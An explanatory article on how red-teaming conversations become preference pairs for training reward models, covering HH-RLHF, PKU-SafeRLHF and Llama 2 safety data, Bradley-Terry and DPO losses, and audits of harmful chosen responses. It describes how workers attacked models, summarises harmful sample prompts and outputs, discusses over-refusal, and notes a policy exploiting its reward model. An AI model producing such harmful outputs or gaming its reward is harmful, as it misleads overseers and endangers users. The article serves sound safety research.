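# Preference data from red-teaming conversations and what reward models learn from it

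## What is a preference pair, and how does a reward model learn from one?

Preference data from red-teaming is training data for chatbots. To create it, people try to provoke a language model into harmful behaviour, compare two of its responses, and mark the one they think is worse. Developers use many thousands of these marks to train chatbots to produce less harmful text. Much of the public evidence about the method comes from a few datasets, especially HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022.

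Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with shoplifting, and the chatbot produces two responses. Response A is a vague tip to go when the shop is busy. Response B is a detailed plan that covers which goods to take, where to stand and how to leave. A worker reads both and marks B as worse.

If the worker typed the request only to see what the chatbot would do, they were red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find and fix its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for both manual and automated probing, and for the later step of updating the model to avoid such output.

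A preference pair is two responses to the same conversation, with a label for which one is better. The better one is called the "chosen" response and the other the "rejected" response. These names are slightly misleading for red-teaming, where the worker's task was to pick the worse response. The worker in the example picked B, so A became the chosen response by default. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) also describes a second task, in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the better response. Both tasks produce records of the same form, so a training program can read them the same way.

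Training involves two models. The reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model, scores any response, and developers train it on preference pairs. The policy is the chatbot itself, and it is the only one of the two that users talk to. Developers train it to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Neither response in the example is a refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first public draft of the company's rules for its models, also uses shoplifting as an example, but one of its two responses is a refusal. When a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, the draft lists "I can't help with that" as the ideal response and a list of methods as the non-ideal one. When the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the draft treats the list as ideal and the refusal as non-ideal.

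That second refusal is an over-refusal, which means the model declined a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question despite the word "kill". The usual explanation is that a model with safety training turns down some harmless requests because they share words or topics with harmful ones.

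The two kinds of refusal are not always easy to tell apart. OpenAI concedes that a thief could use the advice meant for the shop owner, and treats that as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model. The scope of the term is also disputed. *Blind Refusal* (2026) objects that existing tests count a refusal as mistaken only when the request is safe, and so miss refusals to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule. The term has the narrower sense here, as in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), where the query sounds harmful but is benign.

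### From a label to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an internal state at each one. The developer adds a small layer that turns the state at the last token into a single number. The model reads the conversation and the response together, so the score r(A) rates response A as an answer to that conversation.

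The difficulty is that workers supply no scores. They only supply labels such as "B is worse than A". To connect the two, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

```
P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))
```

If the two scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. As r(A) rises above r(B), the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. If 80% of workers would prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

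*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) places the Bradley-Terry formula, which predates chatbots, in a family of choice models that researchers first used to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and choose how to travel through a city. One derivation assumes that each option has a true value, that a person perceives this value with random error, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the formula follows exactly. On this reading, workers who disagree about the shoplifting pair all perceive the same scale of harm, but with different random errors. That is a strong assumption, and Lambert presents the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences rather than a law.

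Training turns the formula into a loss, a number that the training program tries to make small. For one preference pair it is

```
loss = -log P(chosen over rejected)
     = -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected)),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
```

The program scores both responses, computes the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. It repeats this for many batches of pairs. The worse the current scores fit a pair's label, the more that pair affects the adjustment, as the following values show.

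| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability the model gives to the label | Loss | Strength of the pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1.39 | 20% | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

So training adjusts the reward model strongly if it at first scores the detailed shoplifting plan above the vague tip, and hardly at all if it already scores the vague tip much higher.

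When many workers label the same pair, the average loss is lowest where the model's probability matches their split. If 80 of 100 workers mark B as worse, that happens at a gap of 1.39. With only one label, the loss has no minimum and keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Similar pairs with opposite labels limit the gap, and so does stopping training early. Lambert reports that developers most often make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

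The score gap between two responses can predict human choices fairly accurately. Bai and colleagues compared the size of the gap with how often workers had preferred the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the Bradley-Terry curve very well. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly under-confident, meaning they ranked pairs correctly somewhat more often than their score gaps implied.

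This kind of label doesn't record how much worse B is than A, so the loss is the same function of the score gap whether B is slightly worse or enormously worse. The interface that Bai and colleagues built let workers state how strong their preference was, but training only used this to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Some other recipes make more use of preference strength. Lambert explains that Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin inside the loss, so that pairs with a larger difference in ratings needed a larger gap in scores.

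### From scores to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a policy to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then collect preference pairs and fit the reward model, and then begin the reinforcement learning proper. In that last phase the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that score well. No worker needs to look at these new responses, so a few tens of thousands of human comparisons can steer a far larger number of training steps. The reward usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

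```
total reward = r(response) - β × log(π(response) / π_ref(response))
```

Here π(response) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(response) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses about 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

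The KL penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. A policy that moves too far from such text can find bad responses that score highly, or it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues observed the first problem when they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. Both models' scores for the policy rose together at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, the reward model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other did. They nevertheless gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001. Because the divergence was typically below 100, this usually lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected they could have done without the penalty. Most other developers keep it. Lambert's November 2026 edition still lists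 it as the most popular safeguard of its kind, and describes RLHF as one stage of a longer training process that also includes imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any set of scores, the policy that does best under the penalised reward above has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues read this relation backwards. Any policy then implies a score for each response, namely β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains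 into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

```
DPO loss = -log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)]
                 - β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )
```

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the vague shoplifting tip and halved that of the detailed plan. The implied score gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which gives a preference of only 53%. To reach 80%, the ratio of the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million. Small changes per token can produce a shift that large, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over a hundred tokens, a relative change of about 15% per token is enough.

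DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, because the policy doesn't generate responses during training and the program only compares probabilities for existing ones. However, Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better, and points to an oddity in DPO's loss. The loss rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the data at all.

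Both methods take all their information about human preferences from the labels. If response A in the shoplifting example were a polite refusal and response B were the same detailed plan, the worker would again mark B as worse, the record would again list A as chosen, and either loss would again favour A over B. The label would be the same, but training would favour a response that most people would accept instead of a tip for shoplifters. An ordinary preference label records which response is worse, not whether either is acceptable. A worker could record that only by answering another question. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge the safety of each response separately from the comparison, so workers could mark both responses in a pair as safe or both as unsafe.

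## How were red-teaming conversations turned into preference pairs?

HH-RLHF has no such safety labels, and its red-teaming data consists only of comparisons. Anthropic published this data as the "harmless" split, and Bai et al. and Ganguli et al. describe how workers produced it.

### One attack, turn by turn

For the red-teaming that Ganguli and colleagues describe, Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States. It found 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Their goal was to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". About 50 of them carried out 80% of the attacks. An attack went like this:

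1. The worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. Anthropic asked workers to be creative, stick to one topic and avoid obvious profanity.
2. The worker sent the assistant a message.
3. Two responses appeared, and the worker selected the more harmful one.
4. The conversation continued from the selected response. The worker wrote another message, saw two new responses and selected again. Anthropic asked for four such turns, and most conversations had between one and four.
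5. At the end, the worker rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4.

Five attacks, usually on five different topics, made up one paid task.

To get training data, Anthropic inverted each selection, so the worker's pick became the rejected response. Suppose the worker from the shoplifting example goes on to ask about security tags. The two turns then give these records:

| Turn | Conversation so far | Chosen response | Rejected response (the worker's selection) |
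|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for help with shoplifting | A vague tip | A detailed plan |
| 2 | The request, the detailed plan, and a question about security tags | A remark that some tags are easy to remove | Instructions for removing them |

The detailed plan is the rejected response in the first record and part of the conversation in the second. In the helpfulness task, workers selected the better response, so the conversation continued from the chosen response rather than the rejected one.

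### Why workers selected the worse response

Ganguli and colleagues had two reasons for this design. The first was speed. A language model's output is partly random, so a second response to the same message gives the worker another chance to find a failure. If 5% of the responses to a message are harmful, seeing two responses instead of one raises the chance of finding a failure from 5% to 9.75%, assuming the responses are independent. That is close to the doubling that Ganguli and colleagues describe. The relative gain is smaller for messages that often elicit harmful responses. If half of the responses are harmful, a second one raises the chance from 50% to 75%.

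Their second reason was that the selections could train a reward model. Bai and colleagues add that they wanted workers to be able to fully trick and exploit the models, because this suited other work at Anthropic on harmful behaviour.

This design makes conversations get worse as they go on, because each new message from the worker builds on the more harmful of two responses. Bai and colleagues write that conversations move "up" in desirability in their helpfulness data and "down" in their red-team data. Recent papers, such as *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), still describe the dataset this way. Bai and colleagues report that a conversation typically has about four comparisons. If so, in roughly three out of four red-team pairs, the preceding conversation already contains at least one response that a worker chose for being worse.

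Asking for the more harmful response instead of the less harmful one does little damage when there are only two responses. The two selections are logically equivalent, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats them identically. With three or more responses, they would not be equivalent, because picking the worst one leaves the others unranked. The choice of which response the conversation continues from matters more, because it determines the starting point of all the later pairs.

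### Why Anthropic advised others to do it differently

Bai and colleagues came to think the design was good for finding failures but bad for training. They write that after the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like, and that the dataset "only tells models what *not* to do". They believed this had made it harder to train a model both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others who want to train harmless models have workers mostly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction, and they planned to do the same. This was their explanation of problems they had run into, not the result of an experiment comparing the two designs.

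Bai and colleagues also report a difficulty with the recommended design. In early versions, they asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour but also to pick the least harmful response. Workers occasionally found this confusing, which often led to errors in the data. A worker might spend several messages coaxing out a shoplifting plan, finally get one, and then have to select the other response and carry on from there. Bai and colleagues concluded that the task would need clearer instructions.

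Such errors matter because a worker who forgets which response to select produces a reversed label. Suppose 80% of workers consider B worse than A, but one label in ten is flipped by mistake. Then only 74% of the labels favour A, and the best-fitting score gap falls from 1.39 to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly but learns a weaker preference than the workers had. Asking attackers to select the more harmful response avoids this problem because that choice matches what they are already trying to do.

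### How many comparisons there are, and which models wrote the responses

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three rounds, using different models in each.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The base model had 52 billion parameters and was not trained with RLHF. Anthropic wrote a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained the model to behave as if that prompt were always present. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses, most often 16 here, and a reward model picks the best ones for workers to see. The online models were policies that Anthropic trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week over roughly five weeks.

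About 95% of the red-team comparisons therefore come from the base model, against 37% of the helpfulness comparisons, which also cover the better models that came later. The base model was fairly easy to provoke. Ganguli and colleagues found no discernible difference in how successful workers thought their attacks were between models with the long safety prompt and models with just one example conversation to show them the format. Rejection sampling made attacks much harder, but it contributed only 2,000 red-team comparisons.

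These totals exclude the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which Anthropic dropped. In the helpfulness task, it had told workers to choose a button near the middle of the preference scale if both responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. For red-teaming, this filter can remove a pair in which both responses are about equally harmful, but not one in which both are harmful and one is clearly worse, such as the vague tip and the detailed plan.

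The public release differs slightly from these round numbers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the dataset, lists 160,800 training pairs, of which 118,263 are about helpfulness. The other 42,537 are red-team pairs, and the same subtraction gives another 2,312 for testing. According to Anthropic's notes on the release, the red-team pairs come only from base models. That would exclude the 2,000 rejection-sampling comparisons, but the total of 44,849 is close to the 44,000 that includes them, so they may be in the release after all.

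Later users often trim the data further. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removed HH-RLHF samples longer than 512 tokens and kept 35,908 red-team pairs for training. Two papers that report training on the "harmless" data may therefore have used different numbers of pairs.

### The attack transcripts are a separate dataset

Anthropic published a second red-teaming dataset in the same repository, and the two are easy to confuse. The second contains 38,961 transcripts of whole attacks, which is close to the number of red-team pairs, but each entry is a conversation rather than a comparison.

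Each transcript comes with the worker's description of the planned attack, the worker's rating of its success, the type and size of the model, and an automatic harmlessness score. Anthropic's list of fields doesn't include the responses workers passed over, so the transcripts can't supply preference pairs, even though workers compared two responses at every turn.

The transcripts cover more models than the preference pairs do. Ganguli and colleagues had workers attack models of three sizes and four types, without telling them which model they were talking to. Of the 38,961 attacks, 7,871 were on models trained with RLHF, and the red-team split includes none of these models. Another 17,739 were on the 52-billion-parameter model with the safety prompt, and Ganguli and colleagues used the comparisons from these attacks to train their reward model.

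At four comparisons each, 17,739 attacks would give about 71,000 comparisons, far more than the 42,000 that Bai and colleagues report. Several things may explain the gap: some conversations were shorter, Anthropic discarded weak preferences, and workers continued attacking until June 2022, two months after Bai and colleagues published.

The success ratings are the closest thing in either dataset to an absolute harm label, which is a judgment of one response by itself. But each rating covers a whole conversation and comes from the person who was trying to make the attack succeed. Most ratings were near the ends of the 0-to-4 scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

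Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts to see whether they agreed with the attackers. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to successful (3 or 4) and unsuccessful, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They call this poor to fair agreement, so the 35% is only a rough guide to how often the models actually misbehaved.

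The automatic score, which is the lowest score a reward model gave to any of the assistant's responses in the conversation, doesn't settle the question. On average it fell as the workers' ratings rose, but it varied widely among attacks with the same rating. It also isn't an independent check, because the reward model was trained on comparisons made by the same group of workers.

Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers directly how harmful the responses were and how easily someone could act on them. They saw no clear signal in the answers and didn't report them further.

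### What workers asked, and what they counted as harmful

Anthropic never defined "harmful" for the red-teaming task. Ganguli and colleagues considered it too complex and subjective to define, and wanted workers to make their own judgments. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

Chehbouni and colleagues examined how workers used this freedom. They converted the red-team prompts into numerical representations of their meaning and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into ten groups. Nine cover violence, theft, drugs, other crimes, invasions of privacy, sex, racism, insults and swear words, and pranks that could hurt someone. The tenth contains prompts the researchers judged irrelevant.

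The prompts vary widely in severity. Some workers asked how to rape someone or where to get an unmarked gun. Others asked for an actor's home address, how to make a fake vaccine card, or how to get a dog high. One asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward. The clusters are approximate. Examples from the irrelevant group include both a pun that mocks a Hispanic accent and a question about the noises dinosaurs made.

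Chehbouni and colleagues attribute the milder prompts to the missing definition, and argue that many of them could not lead a model to produce anything harmful. This is probably true of the dinosaur example. The alphabet soup question is less clear, because Anthropic had given its regular workers some suggestions that went beyond harm in the everyday sense. It suggested asking questions that assume abilities an AI doesn't have, such as how it got so good at sword fighting, to see whether it plays along. It also suggested asking why it is important to put machine screws in pasta, and said that workers could treat factual errors as harmful. A worker who had read this advice might well ask an AI about its soup and mark the response in which it claims to be eating as worse.

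Reviewers tagged the same 1,000 attacks by subject, and Ganguli and colleagues found that the five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common, possibly in part because Anthropic had encouraged workers to choose only topics they were comfortable with. "Other" was also a common tag, so the list of 20 categories did not cover everything people had tried.

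Some of the variety is superficial. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for a particular group, beginning with a particular letter, and then changing the group and the letter. Mechanical Turk paid by the task rather than by the hour, so workers could earn more by rushing than by writing better attacks.

Workers also attacked the model on subjects they may not have been able to judge. Ganguli and colleagues give the examples of building a bomb and making methamphetamine, where people need some knowledge of weapons or chemistry to tell how dangerous an answer is. A worker without that knowledge might select the longer or more confident of two recipes as the more harmful, even if only the shorter one would work. The reward model would then learn from that label to prefer the more dangerous recipe.

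None of this appears in a preference pair, which contains two texts and a label but no topic, severity or measure of the worker's expertise. Chehbouni and colleagues object in particular to the lack of severity labels, because without them a comparison of two answers about alphabet soup gets the same weight as one about a violent crime.

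## How often are both responses harmful?

Judging each response by itself sorts preference pairs into four kinds, illustrated here with a request for help with shoplifting.

| Kind of pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | A refusal that mentions a food bank | A curt refusal |
| Only the chosen safe | A refusal | A detailed plan |
| Only the rejected safe | A detailed plan | A refusal |
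| Both harmful | A vague tip | A detailed plan |

When a worker picks the more harmful of two responses, that response becomes the rejected one in the preference data. A worker who always picks correctly will therefore never create a pair in which only the rejected response is safe, though mistakes and disagreements about harm can. Ordinary red-teaming produces the other three kinds of pair: both responses are safe, both are harmful, or only the rejected one is harmful. To count each kind, someone has to go back and label each response as harmful or safe on its own.

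Several research groups have estimated how many of the chosen responses are harmful, and their figures range from under 2% to over 82%. Where people judged the responses, the figures range from 35% to about 47%. Most of the remaining spread comes from differences in which pairs the researchers counted and which automatic judge they used.

### Chosen responses in HH-RLHF's red-team split

Chehbouni and colleagues made the most direct count for HH-RLHF. They read 400 conversations from the red-team split to define a set of classes, then hand-labelled a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen responses.

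| Class | Share of about 4,200 | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and gave advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request, or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group |

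Responses in the unhelpful class are harmless only by accident. For example, when one worker asked for a list of perverse words, the model printed a placeholder where a word should have been, and this became the chosen response.

Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate the harmful class with a pair in which a user claims to be a detective looking for someone to frame for murder. The user suggests a homeless man who is in jail for being drunk. The assistant doesn't object to the plan in either response. In the chosen one, it asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick from instead, and in the rejected one, it proposes also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

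The audit covered only chosen responses, but if the chosen response is harmful and the worker was right that the rejected one is more harmful, then both are harmful. On that assumption, both responses are harmful in 43.7% of the split, or about 18,600 of the 42,537 training pairs. Where the worker was wrong, the rejected response may be safe, so 43.7% is an upper limit. In the other 56.3%, the audit can't show whether the rejected response was harmful. For example, the worker may have preferred the placeholder to a list of slurs or to another failed response.

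Workers did sometimes get the order wrong. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) print an HH-RLHF pair that begins with a request for a senator's home address. The rejected response is a refusal, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" The same request appears among the red-team prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues list, and in that split a rejected refusal means that a worker marked the refusal as more harmful. Kumar, Smith and Yadav instead explain the order by saying that "rejected" means less helpful in HH-RLHF.

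The 43.7% has a sampling error of only about 1.5 points either way. Judgment is a bigger source of error, because the researchers labelled the items themselves, and labelled each one only once. As a check, they labelled 400 items a second time and got a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between two raters) of 0.50. With classes of these sizes, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 70% of items. In one disputed case, one annotator called the assistant's lukewarm comment about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful and another called it acceptable.

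The totals changed much less between rounds than the individual labels did. The two rounds gave 162 and 170 harmful items, 184 and 183 unhelpful ones, and 54 and 60 acceptable ones. The second round's counts add up to 413 rather than 400, so at least one of them is wrong. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the label on any particular conversation.

The 43.7% includes much more than dangerous advice. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the workers' view of what was harmful and checked whether the assistant had refused to engage. Some of the red-team prompts are mild, such as a request for English swear words, and a plain answer to one of these could count as harmful.

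They also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it over the whole split. The results were similar, but they aren't independent confirmation because the classifier learned from the same labels. It correctly classified 81% of the harmful items in a validation set but only 52% of the acceptable ones.

### Datasets with safety labels for both responses

With safety labels on both responses, researchers can fill in the table of four kinds directly. For the safety data behind its Llama 2 chatbots, Meta asked annotators to write prompts, focusing on adversarial ones, then choose between responses from two variants of the model and record which responses were safe. Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023) that both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the chosen response was safe in 18%.

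These shares add up to 100% because Meta excluded every pair in which only the rejected response was safe, on the grounds that people would prefer safer responses. Meta doesn't report how many pairs it excluded. If they had made up 5% of the original data, both responses would have been unsafe in about 33% of the original pairs.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, give the same breakdown for an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset in which people labelled the safety of each response. Of the release's roughly 330,000 pairs, only the chosen response was safe in 37.24%, both were safe in 15.68%, and both were unsafe in 47.08%. Chehbouni and colleagues report a similar figure for BeaverTails, a closely related dataset from the same university, whose annotators considered 45% of the preferred responses harmful.

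In Meta's data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and only one was unsafe in 18%, so 35% + 18%/2 = 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the two responses to a prompt had been independent draws, both would have been unsafe in 0.44 × 0.44, or about 19% of pairs, rather than 35%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, about 66% of responses were unsafe, and independence would predict that both were unsafe in 43% of pairs, fairly close to the actual 47%.

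In Meta's data, two responses to the same prompt tended to be both safe or both unsafe. Presumably some prompts drew unsafe responses nearly every time and others hardly ever did. Including the pairs that Meta left out would weaken this tendency, but would eliminate it only if Meta had dropped more than half as many pairs as it kept. A prompt that produces one harmful response will often produce another, so sampling a second response helps less than one might hope.

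The percentages for PKU-SafeRLHF also depend on how its makers paired the responses. In closely related work, Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt and paired each with every other, giving 3 to 15 pairs per prompt. If one prompt has six harmful responses and another has three safe ones, 15 of the 18 pairs (83%) contain two harmful responses, even though only one of the two prompts drew harmful responses. The training split of the release that Duan and colleagues used has 297,394 pairs but only 14,016 different prompts, or about 21 pairs per prompt, so a few difficult prompts could greatly affect the total.

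*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with over 300,000 pairs and uses the subset with one safe and one unsafe response, which has 51,166 pairs. That is about 17% of the data, less than half the 37.24% that Duan and colleagues report. A different release or the removal of duplicates might explain the gap, but neither paper discusses it.

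### How the share changes as models improve

The share of both-harmful pairs can change within a single project. Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot in three rounds and tracked the number of pairs of each type in every round. The latest model wrote the responses each time, starting with Alpaca-7B, which gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts. Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after the third round.

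A model's share of both-harmful pairs can't exceed its share of harmful responses, so on prompts like these it could be at most 53% for Alpaca-7B and 2.45% for the final model.

The training data would not have improved that much. The final model wrote none of it, since the third round used the previous model's responses. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts they had written to break the latest model, because it handled most of the old ones safely. With only the old prompts, most pairs would have had two safe responses.

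HH-RLHF's red-team split had no comparable progression, because nearly all of its responses came from a base model without RLHF. Its 43.7% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for data from current chatbots.

Some developers now design their preference data to exclude pairs in which both responses are harmful. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of Nvidia's language models, describes safety data in which the chosen response to a harmful prompt is meant to be safe and the rejected one unsafe. Five open-source models wrote the candidate responses, and filters removed unsafe ones from the chosen side. Any both-harmful pairs that remain are there because the filters mistook a harmful response for a safe one.

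### Why the published figures disagree

The most extreme figures come from automatic judges. Duan and colleagues tested chosen responses with Perspective, a web service that scores text for toxicity, and the Beaver classifier from Peking University. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each response was safe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

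| Source | Dataset and release | What was counted | Judge | Chosen response harmful | Both harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | HH-RLHF, red-team split | About 4,200 chosen responses | The researchers | 43.7% | At most 43.7% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | BeaverTails, over 300,000 pairs | Preferred responses | The dataset's annotators | 45% | Not given |
| *Llama 2* | Meta's own safety data | Pairs, except those with only the rejected response safe | Meta's annotators | 35% | 35% |
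| Duan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, early release | Pairs | The dataset's annotators | 47.08% | 47.08% |
| Duan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, early release | Chosen responses | Beaver classifier | 8.03% | Not given |
| Duan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, early release | Chosen responses | Perspective | 1.58% | Not given |
| Duan and colleagues | HH-RLHF, split not stated | Chosen responses | Beaver classifier | 33.88% | Not given |
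| Duan and colleagues | HH-RLHF, split not stated | Chosen responses | Perspective | 4.04% | Not given |
| Kumar and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, release not stated | 43,452 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | About 81.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues | HH-RLHF, single-turn pairs | 49,388 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 6.6% | About 4.8% |

The Beaver classifier flags 33.88% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, while Perspective flags 4.04%. Duan and colleagues explain that Perspective mainly detects explicit toxicity, while the Beaver classifier also detects implicit kinds such as non-violent unethical behaviour. Perspective would probably not flag polite instructions for shoplifting, so its figure is closer to a measure of offensive language than of harm. It is unclear whether these responses came only from the red-team split. If they included helpfulness data, both figures understate the rate in red-teaming.

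On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Beaver classifier flagged only 46.65% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. It also flagged 8.03% of the chosen responses but 40.71% of the whole dataset. Half of the responses in paired data are rejected, so it would have had to flag about 73% of the rejected responses to reach 40.71% overall. That is impossible if it flagged fewer than half of the unsafe ones, even if it flagged every safe one. The figures probably describe different samples, and the 8.03% is weak evidence against the 47.08% from human labels.

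#### The 82.2% figure for PKU-SafeRLHF

This figure from Kumar and colleagues is far above the 47.08% from human labels, possibly because they used the wrong preference label. They cite *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the paper on a later version of the dataset, which records separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed shoplifting plan could easily be preferred for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. They describe the chosen response as the safer of the two but don't name the label or the release.

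Their own numbers make it possible to check. They report that 82.2% of chosen responses were unsafe and 2.1% of rejected responses were safe, and that 16.0% of pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The rest follows by subtraction:

```
both safe               = (100 - 82.2) - 16.0 = 1.8%
only the rejected safe  = 2.1 - 1.8           = 0.3%
both harmful            = 82.2 - 0.3          = 81.9%
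```

They very probably used the harmlessness label. If they had used the helpfulness label, harmful answers would often have been chosen over refusals, and many pairs would have only the rejected response safe. By their own count, about one pair in 300 is like this, which also undercuts their remark that the safety labels are "effectively inverted". In the other pairs with a harmful chosen response, the rejected one is harmful too.

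An overly strict judge is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o-mini seems to be more lenient than people. Kumar and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 200 responses from their experiments. The two disagreed on 14, and in 13 of those the model had passed a response that people considered unsafe.

That leaves the selection of pairs as the most likely cause. Their 43,452 pairs are about an eighth of the number in the early release, and they don't explain how they arrived at that number. Until someone identifies the subset, the 82.2% shouldn't be quoted as a figure for PKU-SafeRLHF as a whole.

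#### The 6.6% figure for HH-RLHF

The low figure for HH-RLHF is easier to explain. Kumar and colleagues counted 49,388 single-turn pairs, but the whole red-team split has only 44,849 pairs, and most come from later turns. With about four comparisons per conversation, roughly 11,200 red-team pairs would be single-turn. More than three quarters of the pairs they counted must therefore be helpfulness data, where a harmful response would be unusual.

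Even so, the figure gives a rough upper limit for the red-team pairs. If all of the roughly 3,260 harmful chosen responses (6.6% of 49,388) came from those 11,200 pairs, the rate there would be about 29%. That is below the audit's 43.7%, but it covers only first turns, before workers had started steering conversations toward harm, and the judge tends to miss harm.

### How to count both-harmful pairs in a new dataset

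Most of these disagreements would be easy to avoid in a new count. A sensible procedure would be:

1. Record the dataset, release, split and preference label, along with the number of pairs before any filtering.
2. Sample prompts or whole conversations at random and take one random pair from each, so that a prompt with many responses doesn't dominate. About 1,070 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and 385 for a margin of 5.
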